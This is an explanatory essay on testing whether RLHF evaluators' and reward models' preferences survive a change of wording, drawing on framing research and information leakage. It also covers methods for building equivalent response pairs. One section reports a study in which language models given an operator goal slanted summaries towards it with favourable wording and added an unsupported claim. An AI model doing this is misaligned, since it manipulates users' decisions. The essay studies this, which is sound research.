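# Testing whether preferences between AI responses survive a change of description

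## Comparing AI responses and comparing the outcomes they lead to

Companies improve AI assistants partly by having an evaluator read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, then training the assistant to produce more responses like the winner. Many people treat a large collection of these choices as a record of what the evaluator wants to happen in the world, such as more patients recovering or code that runs. A redescription test checks this interpretation. The tester keeps the result of following the advice fixed, changes the words that present it, and sees whether the evaluator's ranking stays the same.

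Suppose a patient asks an assistant what to do about an illness, and the assistant recommends a treatment. One version of the response gives the recovery rate as "90 of 100 patients recover", and the other as "10 of 100 do not". Both describe the same hundred patients, and each patient either recovers or doesn't, so anyone who follows the advice has a 90% chance of recovery whichever version they read. A response's outcome is the state of the world, or the probabilities over such states, that follows if someone acts on it. Two responses that present the same outcome in different words, as these do, are a redescription pair. If an evaluator regularly picks the first version over the second, the reason can't be that more patients recover.

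### Who compares, and how

The comparisons are used in a family of training methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual setup, which Lambert (2025) describes at length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model writes two responses to one prompt and a person marks which is better. That person is often a paid annotator, but sometimes an ordinary user who is shown two answers during a conversation with a chatbot.

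The form of the question varies. Arena, a public site where people compare models, has a button for a tie. A common five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. A comparison in which the evaluator must pick one response is called a forced choice. Developers also collect ratings, which score a single response on its own, but Lambert reports that they mostly train on rankings. They usually discard the strength of the preference too, and keep only a winner and a loser. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

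In the treatment example, one annotator may think the two versions are equally good and click the first only because they have to choose one, while another may think the first is far better. Once the developers reduce the data to winners and losers, these two judgments look the same.

Annotators' understanding of what they are judging is also less settled than the data format suggests. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that annotators are typically asked which output is better with only limited instructions, though Lambert describes commercial contracts that come with long and detailed guidelines. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the best reply depends on how the annotator ranks accuracy, referral to a doctor and sparing the user anxiety. An annotator who ranks sparing anxiety first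 might well favour "90 of 100 patients recover", and would be following a defensible principle.

The evaluator can be a person, a reward model or a language-model judge. Developers train a reward model on comparisons to score responses, then use the scores to train or select other outputs. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses. A widely copied judge prompt, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, contains instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Several of those criteria are properties of a text, and the prompt contains no instruction to work out what would happen to a reader who took the advice.

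### From choices to scores

To turn a list of winners and losers into scores, developers need a model of how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes, statisticians first developed for matches between players. Each player has a hidden strength, and the stronger player usually wins but not always. For two responses d and e to the same prompt, the model reads:

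P(d preferred to e) = σ(u(d) − u(e))

Here P is the probability that the evaluator picks d, and u(d) and u(e) are the scores of the two responses, which correspond to the players' strengths. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero and approaches 1 as z grows. If d has a score of 2.0 and e a score of 1.5, the gap is 0.5 and the evaluator picks d about 62% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

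A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Sun argues that this Bradley-Terry objective is only one way to train a reward model, because later training depends on ranking responses correctly and can tolerate considerable distortion in the scores. On that view, a tester should worry most about changes in rank.

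The reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and the label records which response annotators preferred. Neither records whether any patients recovered. If annotators prefer "90 of 100 patients recover" to an equivalent wording often enough, the fitted model will score the first wording higher, and an assistant trained against the model will learn to write that way.

### The outcome-only assumption

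To read comparisons as preferences over states of the world, one has to add something to the formula:

u(d) = v(o(d))

Here o(d) is the outcome that response d leads to, and v assigns a value to each outcome. Under this equation, a response's score depends only on its outcome, so its wording can affect the score only by changing the outcome.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make a closely related assumption in robotics. Their paper, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposes a single framework for everything a robot might learn from a person's behaviour, including spoken commands. Rewards are defined on trajectories, the sequences of things a robot does, so a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. They therefore use a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The chance that a person chooses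 an option then depends on the expected reward of what the option maps to. With two options and the person's rationality parameter set to one, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with v(o(d)) in place of u(d).

For plain comparisons, Jeon and colleagues take the grounding to be the identity, since a person who compares two robot trajectories sees the same trajectories that the reward is assigned to. This assumption doesn't carry over to a chatbot, because an evaluator who reads a paragraph about a treatment has to imagine what would happen to a patient who takes it.

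Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study how the outcomes people imagine affect preference data. Someone whose only goal in chess is to win may keep choosing sequences in which the opponent loses a queen, because they expect a win to follow. A learner that ignores this expectation could conclude that the person values capturing queens for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy propose an axiom that a person prefers one partial sequence to another exactly when they prefer the distribution of futures they imagine after the first to the one they imagine after the second. When the partial sequences are responses, this is the outcome-only assumption, with o(d) understood as the outcome the evaluator expects. Expectations can be wrong, and two evaluators who want the same things may disagree because they predict different results. The treatment example limits this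 problem by stating the recovery rate in both versions.

There is a good reason to want the assumption to hold. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that in many settings an assistant's usefulness comes from what happens after the user acts on its output, not from the output itself. But evaluators don't always judge responses this way, and the annotator who cares about sparing the patient anxiety is a fair counterexample. Counting the patient's peace of mind as part of the outcome would remove the counterexample, but the two versions of the response would then lead to different outcomes, and the test requires the outcome to be the same. So the tester has to say beforehand what the outcome includes. If it includes only the chance of recovery, a failed test shows that something else influenced the evaluator, which may be a legitimate reason for the preference.

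### Two tests

The assumption yields two predictions. In test A, the evaluator compares the two members of a redescription pair, d₁ and d₂. Both lead to the same outcome, so o(d₁) = o(d₂) and therefore u(d₁) = u(d₂). The probability of choosing d₁ is then σ(0), or one half. Over many forced choices, the evaluator should choose "90 of 100 patients recover" about half the time and "10 of 100 do not" about half the time.

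Test B needs a second outcome. Suppose another treatment, with the same cost and side effects, cures 85 patients in 100. A response can recommend it with "85 of 100 patients recover" or with "15 of 100 do not". Each treatment then has two descriptions, which makes four pairings. In all four, the gap in scores is v(90% recover) − v(85% recover), because the calculation no longer includes the descriptions. An evaluator should therefore rank the better treatment first at the same rate in all four pairings.

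This example shows how an evaluator might fail. The outcomes have invented values of 2.0 and 1.5, and a response gets a bonus to its score if it contains "recover" in place of "do not". The table shows how often the evaluator would pick the first response in each row.

| First response against second response | No bonus | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: "90 recover" against "10 do not" | 50% | 55% | 69% |
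| Test B: "90 recover" against "85 recover" | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Test B: "10 do not" against "15 do not" | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Test B: "90 recover" against "15 do not" | 62% | 67% | 79% |
| Test B: "10 do not" against "85 recover" | 62% | 57% | 43% |

Both bonuses cause a failure in test A. Only the larger one causes a reversal in test B, shown in the last row, where the evaluator more often picks the treatment that cures fewer people. In general, a reversal occurs only if the bonus exceeds the difference in value between the outcomes.

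A reversal is the stronger evidence because almost anything can decide the evaluator's choice in test A. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe exact indifference as a "knife's-edge", because the slightest improvement to either option settles the choice. An evaluator might, for example, always compare recovery rates first and look at the wording only when the rates are equal. In test A this evaluator would pick "90 of 100 patients recover" every time, a far more lopsided result than the 69% in the table. In test B it would never reverse. Its ranking of outcomes is intact, and its habit makes no difference to patients, since both responses in the test A pair recommend the same treatment.

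A reward model computes a fixed score for each text, and two different texts will hardly ever get exactly the same score, so test A will nearly always have a winner. If the same kind of wording wins across many pairs, the tester has learned that it raises the score somewhat. Test B is needed to compare that effect with the effect of five extra recoveries in a hundred.

Passing test B is not conclusive either, because the outcomes may have differed too much for the wording to change the preference. The test is clearest when one outcome is better in some respect and worse in none, as with the two treatments here. When outcomes involve a trade-off, the evaluator may have no firm ranking even before the wording changes.

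Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports a study of a real trade-off, in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgical patients, 90 lived through the operation and the period after it, and 34 were alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 lived through the treatment, but only 22 were alive after five years. Other respondents read the same statistics as deaths: 10 during or soon after surgery and 66 within five years, compared with none during radiation and 78 within five years. In the survival version 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

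Most respondents chose surgery under both descriptions, so the group's ranking did not change. But the share choosing surgery changed substantially, contrary to the stricter prediction that it would stay the same. If we treat the group as a single Bradley-Terry evaluator, surgery's lead over radiation shrank from about 1.5 to about 0.24 on the score scale, even though the patients' prospects did not differ between versions. If the two sets of respondents were alike, many of them would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

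### Description invariance

Both tests rest on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should not change judgments or choices. It comes from the theory of rational choice, where it is also called extensionality, a term Tversky and Kahneman take from the economist Kenneth Arrow. They remark that theorists seldom list it as an axiom because it is already built into their notation. A decision model typically represents an option as a random variable, in effect a list of results with their probabilities, so two wordings that yield the same list count as one option. The expression v(o(d)) builds in invariance in the same way.

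RLHF inherits the principle along with the rest of the theory. Lambert explains that the justification for summarising someone's preferences in a single number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem, which starts from preferences over outcomes and their probabilities. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) state the principle in a form that testers can use directly: if people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, the versions should elicit the same preference when people see them separately. They show that people often violate this, most famously in a problem about an epidemic, where preferences changed when the same outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. They therefore recommend deliberately framing a decision in more than one way to find out how robust a preference is, and a redescription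 test does this for AI responses.

Whether two descriptions are equivalent, though, depends on what the evaluator knows. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) treats equivalence as relative to the decision maker's own theory of the world, so two descriptions that an experimenter considers identical may be different options to someone who doesn't know the fact that connects them. Nearly all evaluators will see that 90 out of 100 leaves 10, but many might not know the fact that connects two descriptions of a technical claim in medicine or law.

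McKenzie and colleagues dispute that invariance binds a rational person even then. They argue that it assumes the person has complete preferences, so that any two options are either ranked or exactly equal, and that the wording conveys nothing else about the choice. They gave participants a case much like the treatment example, in which a doctor could say that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick, and added a pie chart to show that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by which description the doctor chose.

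## Writing two responses that describe the same outcome

A doctor who mentions that 20% of patients remain sick, when it would be just as true that 80% are cured, may be hinting that the treatment is a poor one. A patient who takes the hint is responding to something real, although the two descriptions have the same literal content. Anyone who writes a redescription pair therefore has to decide what makes two responses "the same", and there are three standards to choose from:

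- Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other, so that one can't be true while the other is false.
- They are information equivalent if the writer's choice between them gives the reader no information that matters to the decision.
- They are equivalent in their consequences if readers of either one would act alike and end up in the same state.

Most framing research has relied on logical equivalence, the easiest kind to check. Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced a stricter standard, information equivalence, in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They argued that a framing effect casts doubt on someone's rationality only if the descriptions meet this standard.

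Equivalence of consequences also requires that readers be equally likely to follow either response. The two versions of the treatment advice lead to the same outcome for anyone who follows them, but more people may follow one version than the other. In experiments that Sher and McKenzie review in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, people were more likely to accept a treatment after reading its survival rate than after reading its mortality rate. Suppose that 90% of patients recover with treatment and 50% recover without it. If 80 of 100 readers accept the treatment after reading "90 of 100 patients recover", 82 of the 100 will recover (72 with the treatment and 10 without). If only 60 of 100 accept it after reading "10 of 100 do not", 74 will recover. An evaluator who cares only about recoveries should prefer the first version, and a tester would be wrong to attribute that preference to a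 liking for positive wording. The tester can ask human evaluators to assume that the patient follows the advice, though this instruction may have no effect on a reward model.

### How paraphrases, gain-loss pairs and hedges can fail

Even a logically equivalent paraphrase can leak information. McKenzie and colleagues list the choice between a number and a verbal label among the many choices that can do this. For example, "take six tablets over the day" and "take half a dozen tablets over the day" are logically equivalent, but a reader might infer from "half a dozen" that the exact number isn't critical. If some readers then take five or seven tablets, the two responses differ in their consequences too. A paraphrase can also fail to be logically equivalent, usually because the writer has dropped a qualification.

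Researchers have disputed whether gain-loss pairs are logically equivalent, though simple arithmetic seems to show that they are. In the epidemic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Some respondents read that under one programme "200 people will be saved", and others that "400 people will die". McKenzie and colleagues collect several objections to treating these as the same. Kühberger pointed out that the first sentence leaves out what happens to the other 400 people, and the framing effect disappeared when participants read a full description. Mandel argued that people naturally take the sentence to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which doesn't imply 400 deaths. Geurts noted that the two descriptions are not synonymous, since someone who is glad that 200 people will be saved is not thereby glad that 400 will die. McKenzie and colleagues think these objections have limited force.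 The "at least" reading is implausible for gambles over money, where the same effect occurs, and they see no clear reason to require synonyms if two descriptions carry the same information.

The incompleteness is still worth fixing. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* adds that the gamble in the epidemic problem spells out both possibilities, so it differs from the other option in completeness as well as in risk. In the treatment example, a tester could write "90 of 100 patients recover and 10 do not" and "10 of 100 patients do not recover and 90 do". These are logically equivalent, but they differ mainly in order. An evaluator's indifference between them would be weak evidence about the one-sided wordings that assistants often produce.

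Adding or removing a hedge more clearly changes the information in a response. "This drug causes headaches" entails "this drug may cause headaches", but not the other way round. Putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of a claim doesn't change the claim, but it adds information about the writer's confidence, which a sensible reader should take into account. Such a pair is information equivalent only if the reader has grounds to disregard the hedge, for example because the assistant attaches it to every answer. The consequences may also differ, because a hedge can lead someone to ask a doctor for a second opinion, while confident wording can lead people to rely on a wrong answer. With hedges, a tester usually has to settle for a weaker equivalence, where both responses recommend the same action and that action has the same result.

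### What a choice of words gives away

Information leakage is what a listener can rightly infer from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions. The standard example is a cup with water up to the halfway mark. People are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, and "half full" if it used to be empty.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether listeners pick up on this without realising it. They gave participants a full glass and an empty glass. "Just to get things started", they asked each participant to pour water from one into the other and place "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup", depending on the group, on a marked square. Participants who heard "half-empty" put down the glass that had started full more often than those who heard "half-full". The same happened when the experimenters asked for cups that were a quarter or three-quarters full or empty. Follow-up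 questionnaires showed that participants didn't know what the experiment was about.

Another experiment measured how strongly the background affects speakers. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black and one white. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three black rolls are more than expected from the first die and fewer than expected from the second.

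A listener can use this regularity to work backwards. Let C be a background fact, such as "black is the rare colour on this die", and suppose that speakers use description A more often when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

If the only alternative is description B, speakers must use B less often when C is true. By Bayes' rule, hearing A then makes C more likely and hearing B makes it less likely, so:

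P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Given the figures from the dice experiment, a listener who starts out 50% confident that black is the rare colour rather than the common one should become about 70% confident after hearing that black came up three times out of six. Hearing instead that white came up three times out of six should lower that confidence to about 21%.

Two logically equivalent statements, A and B, can have this effect because a listener also learns which one the speaker said. Sher and McKenzie accept that the same things follow from A and from B, but the fact that a speaker said A is not equivalent to the fact that a speaker said B.

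Readers can infer a writer's opinion from the wording, as well as a reference point. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Duchon and others in which participants played supervisors and set a research team's budget. Participants gave the team more money after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 of the 50 had not. Sher and McKenzie then studied how people write such reports. Some participants read about a superb team, with leading researchers who took on very difficult projects, and others read about an incompetent team with the same success rate. When participants described the team's record to a supervisor, those who had read about the superb team were much more likely to report the number of successes. A supervisor who reads about 30 successes therefore has some evidence that the writer thinks well of the team, and a bigger budget may be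 a reasonable response.

People might draw these inferences and still be swayed by something else. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the inferences cause framing effects by splitting an experiment between two groups. The first group read about a high-school basketball player whose performance was "quite unusual" and who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. They then guessed the percentage of shots a typical player makes, averaging 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed". Each person in the second group received one of these guesses, along with a neutral description that gave both the player's hits and his misses. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the player 5.50 on average if the guess came from a "made" reader and 4.46 if it came from a "missed" reader. Participants who rated him after reading a slanted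 description themselves gave him 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed". The inference alone therefore produced a gap of about 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the wording itself, and the two gaps did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, participants who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what was typical.

The tester can therefore reduce leakage by providing the reference point. If both versions of the treatment advice also state that the standard treatment cures 80 of 100 patients, the evaluator has less reason to guess from the wording whether 90 is good. Telling evaluators that a coin toss decided the wording is less dependable. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 participants and found that limiting the speaker's freedom to choose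 a description reduced the framing effect only some of the time, while making the speaker and listener competitors reduced it consistently.

The account has less support for choices between a sure result and a gamble. In a preliminary experiment on the epidemic problem, Sher and McKenzie found that 81% of people who preferred the sure programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so a listener could learn something about a speaker's preference from that description. However, people tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms whichever option they preferred, while the classic problem describes both options as gains or both as losses. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown how describing both options as gains would leak information in favour of one of them.

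Some descriptions of the same outcome are more informative than others. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, study people's tendencies to describe a set with two parts, such as exam passes and fails, by mentioning the part that has grown or the part that is larger. If most writers would mention 90 recoveries by default, a reader learns little from "90 of 100 patients recover" and more from "10 of 100 do not recover".

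### Whether a language model's wording carries information

These experiments all involve human speakers. A language model might produce "recover" or "do not recover" for reasons unrelated to the treatment, in which case a reader who took the wording as a hint about the treatment would be mistaken.

There is good evidence that a model's wording depends on the goal in its instructions. For *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, each with three facts in favour of an option and three against. They gave twelve model configurations the same facts in the same order and asked for a short summary to help with the decision. The instructions contained no goal in the neutral condition. In the other condition, the instructions gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan, but no advice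 on how to achieve it.

The summaries kept nearly all the facts, and the share of unfavourable facts included fell only from 99.6% to 98.5% when the model had a goal. But in the insurance example, an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 in the neutral summary became "just $8,900", and a rule that excludes most out-of-network care appeared under the label "Emergency safety net". A language-model judge scored each mention of a fact as 1 if the wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose for all twelve configurations, by about 0.20 overall, which is equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable. Favourable facts also tended to move towards the front of the summary. The effects were strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

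A reader who sees "just $8,900" therefore has some evidence about what the assistant's operator wants. This is information leakage, but it should often have the opposite effect to the doctor's choice of words. A favourable description is a kind of recommendation when it comes from a doctor who wants the patient to get well, but a reason for caution when it comes from an assistant with an enrolment target.

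*JANUS* does not settle whether a model is more likely to write "90 of 100 patients recover" when 90 is a good result for that disease. Sher and McKenzie found that people's choice of wording leaks this kind of information. The goal-driven summaries in *JANUS* also do more than redescribe the same facts. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which presents identical facts from different angles, from emphasis framing, which stresses some true facts over others. The insurance summary does both, and it also claims that the out-of-network rule keeps premiums low, which wasn't among the facts the model received.

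The summaries therefore make poor redescription pairs, and a tester who checked only that both versions contained the same six facts would miss the problem. Human readers noticed it more often. Giannouris and colleagues showed two annotators the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without saying which summary came from which condition. For the high-scoring pairs, the annotators picked the goal-driven summary as more likely to make a reasonable person take the favoured action in 80% of judgments, and as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence justified in 56%. The figures for the low-scoring pairs were 50% and 14%. Asking both questions is useful because a summary may be persuasive without being misleading.

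### Templates and existing text

The simplest way to make redescription pairs is to use a fixed template with a slot for a number, such as "N of 100 patients recover" and "100 − N of 100 patients do not recover". The tester can check by arithmetic that each description entails the other, and can produce thousands of pairs that differ in the same way.

Any accidental difference in the template then appears in every pair. When N is 90, the favourable version has a bigger number, contains no negation and is two words shorter, and an evaluator might prefer it for any of these reasons. Adding pairs in which N is 10 separates the effect of favourable wording from the effect of a bigger number, because the favourable version then has the smaller number. Replacing "do not recover" with "stay ill" removes the negation and cuts the difference in length to one word. But a patient who dies neither recovers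 nor stays ill, so the response would have to rule out deaths. Since an evaluator may react to a particular sentence pattern, a tester needs several templates for each kind of change.

Testers can also search existing data for two responses to the same prompt that make the same recommendation in different words. These pairs are more natural than ones made from templates, and in a preference dataset they may already come with an annotator's choice. But people rarely change only one thing when they write a different response. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts also contain more typos. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts would then measure the effect of typos as well as sentiment. Comparing only near-duplicates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

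Texts that report the same finding often differ in how certain they sound. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset that pairs sentences from scientific papers with news sentences about the same findings. About 24% of the human-written news sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the paper sentence. A search for texts on the same finding would treat these pairs as duplicates.

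A two-way entailment check can catch such cases if the tester checks hedges as well as facts. For example, "the drug causes headaches" entails "the drug may cause headaches," so a check in that direction alone would accept the pair. The tester can then discard pairs with very different lengths and ask people whether the two texts in each remaining pair mean the same thing.

### Rewriting with a language model

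A language model can paraphrase any response, which gives more variety than templates and more control than mining, but it may change the meaning. Belem and colleagues give an example in which a radiology report mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A paraphrase by the model Qwen3 8B dropped the uncertainty and gave the disease as the explanation.

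To find out how common this is, they gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which were chosen for containing a hedge or a similar marker. The models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones as news or simplified the medical ones for patients. The researchers then showed a language-model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, each original and its rewrite, without identifying the original, and asked which expressed more certainty. They did this twice for each pair, reversing the order the second time, and counted opposite verdicts as a tie. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the level of certainty.

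| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The two paraphrase columns matter most to a tester because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology texts. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, almost as many as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

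A paraphrase can ruin a redescription test if it changes more than the wording. Suppose a tester paraphrases a set of responses to see whether evaluators care about wording, and the evaluators prefer the paraphrases. If many of the paraphrases sound more confident than the originals, the result may reflect a preference for confidence.

Belem and colleagues tried to prevent the changes in certainty with better prompts. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added instructions, one at a time, to include no unsupported content and to keep the original degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across models. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which largely removed the average bias, but a tester who needs sound individual pairs still has to check each rewrite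 against its source and reject the bad ones. Differences in length, which could matter because deleting a hedge saves words, did not fully account for the effect when the researchers controlled for them.

Human ratings are only a rough check. When 129 people compared the certainty of 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. This supports using the judge in place of a single annotator, but it also means that some of the changes in the table are debatable. However, random disagreement would not explain why most models lean towards more certainty. A tester who wants people to confirm that two responses are equally confident should collect many ratings for each pair.

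### Cancelling a rewriter's side effects

Checking each pair catches only the changes that the tester thought to look for. Reber and colleagues developed a method, RATE, that can remove the average effect of other changes without the tester having to list them.

To measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute, such as whether a response describes a treatment by how many patients recover, RATE compares two rewrites of a response that has the attribute. A language model first rewrites the response to remove the attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. If the rewriter also fixes typos and tidies the formatting, comparing the original with the first rewrite would mix the effect of those changes with the effect of the attribute. Comparing the two rewrites avoids this because both have been tidied.

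Let R be the reward model's score and y an original response with the attribute. The first rewrite, y₀, lacks the attribute, and the second rewrite, y₀₁, has it again. The two estimates of the attribute's effect are:

Single rewrite: R(y) − R(y₀)

Double rewrite: R(y₀₁) − R(y₀)

For an original without the attribute, the first rewrite y₁ adds it and the second rewrite y₁₀ removes it, so the double-rewrite estimate is R(y₁) − R(y₁₀). RATE averages these differences over all the originals.

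The researchers tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. One review, with typos in about 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers the review's score by 2.0 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

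The correction also matters for real reward models. Reber and colleagues estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness when they simply compared responses with and without each attribute than when they used RATE. They suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long responses may largely reflect other differences between long and short responses. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs roughly $60.

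Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must add to the score without interacting with the attribute. A rewriter that made the wording more confident when it turned losses into gains, but not when it did the reverse, would break the first assumption.

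Certainty inflation may also cause trouble because it can build up over repeated rewrites. The first rewrite removes typos, leaving none for the second to fix. But when Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. RATE compares a twice-rewritten text with a once-rewritten one, so the twice-rewritten text may sound more certain. Suppose the extra round adds an amount d to the score. The estimate is then too high by d for originals that have the attribute, because their twice-rewritten version has it, and too low by d for originals that lack it. If the tester starts with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the overall average. Half of the originals in a gain-loss test should therefore describe gains and half losses.

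RATE estimates an average, so it can't show that any particular pair is equivalent. It also doesn't protect against the rewriter changing the recommended treatment or the recovery rate, so the tester still has to check that both responses describe the same outcome.

### Fixing the action and the payoff

It is hard to tell from reading two responses whether they would lead readers to act the same way. One solution is to design a task with only a few possible actions and set the payoff of each in advance.

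Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, used such a task to study information leakage. In each of 73 pairs of students, a messenger chose between two equivalent descriptions, and a guesser inferred from the chosen description whether the reference point was high or low. In the first 16 rounds, both scored a point if the guess was correct. In the next 16, the guesser still scored for a correct guess, but the messenger scored only if the guess was wrong. When cooperating, messengers chose informative descriptions and guessers drew inferences from them. When competing, messengers no longer chose descriptions according to the reference point, and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from the two descriptions. The competitive rounds always came second, so practice or fatigue may have contributed, but the result is consistent with what Ghasemi and colleagues found.

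A tester could ask readers to choose one of two boxes after an assistant has recommended the first. In one version, the assistant might say that the box pays out 90 times in 100, and in the other, that it fails to pay 10 times in 100. The tester controls the boxes, so the wording doesn't change the result of choosing either one. If readers also see the odds for both boxes, they can infer little more from the wording.

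The wording may still change how many readers take the advice, but here the tester can count them. This is more direct than asking annotators to predict what a reasonable person would do, as Giannouris and colleagues did, but it requires a fairly large number of readers. If about 80% of readers follow the advice and 400 people read each version, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 5.5 percentage points. A tester who considers a gap of three percentage points important would need well over 1,000 readers for each version. Choosing a box is also very different from deciding on a medical treatment, and people who ignore the wording when a few points are at stake may not ignore it when they are ill.

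## Measuring whether a ranking changes with the description

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language-model judge ranks treatments differently when their descriptions change. The tester writes 200 questions from patients with different illnesses, and two responses to each. The responses recommend different treatments, one of which cures five more patients in every hundred. As in test B, every question has two versions. In version 1, the better treatment has the favourable wording, such as "90 of 100 patients recover", while the worse one is described as "15 of 100 patients do not recover". Version 2 swaps the wordings, so the better treatment has "10 of 100 patients do not recover" and the worse one has "85 of 100 patients recover". If the wording makes no difference, the judge should pick the better treatment equally often in both versions.

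Before collecting any verdicts, the tester has to decide who sees which version, what kinds of answer to allow and which response comes first.

### One evaluator or separate groups

If the evaluators are people, the tester can show everyone both versions or randomly assign each person to one. Showing both reveals who changes their answer, but people may recognise the second version and stick to their earlier answer to be consistent.

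LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, report both kinds of data from one study. They gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the epidemic problem in random order, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. The students' first answers amount to a comparison of separate groups. In those answers, 25% chose the gamble after reading about lives saved and 57% after reading about lives lost, a gap of 32 percentage points. Between their first and second answers, 28% of the students switched, 21% in the predicted direction and 7% in the other, for a net shift of only 14 points.

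Students who scored high on a scale of how much they enjoy effortful thinking were more consistent across the two versions than other students (79% against 65%), but the wording affected their first answers just as much. So a person who gives the same answer twice may have noticed the connection between the versions, and the wording of the first may still have swayed them.

Separate groups avoid this problem, but they don't show how many individuals would switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs alone can't accurately estimate the extent of framing effects. The students' first answers imply that at least 32% would have chosen differently under the other version, but the figure could be as high as 82% because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the group totals.

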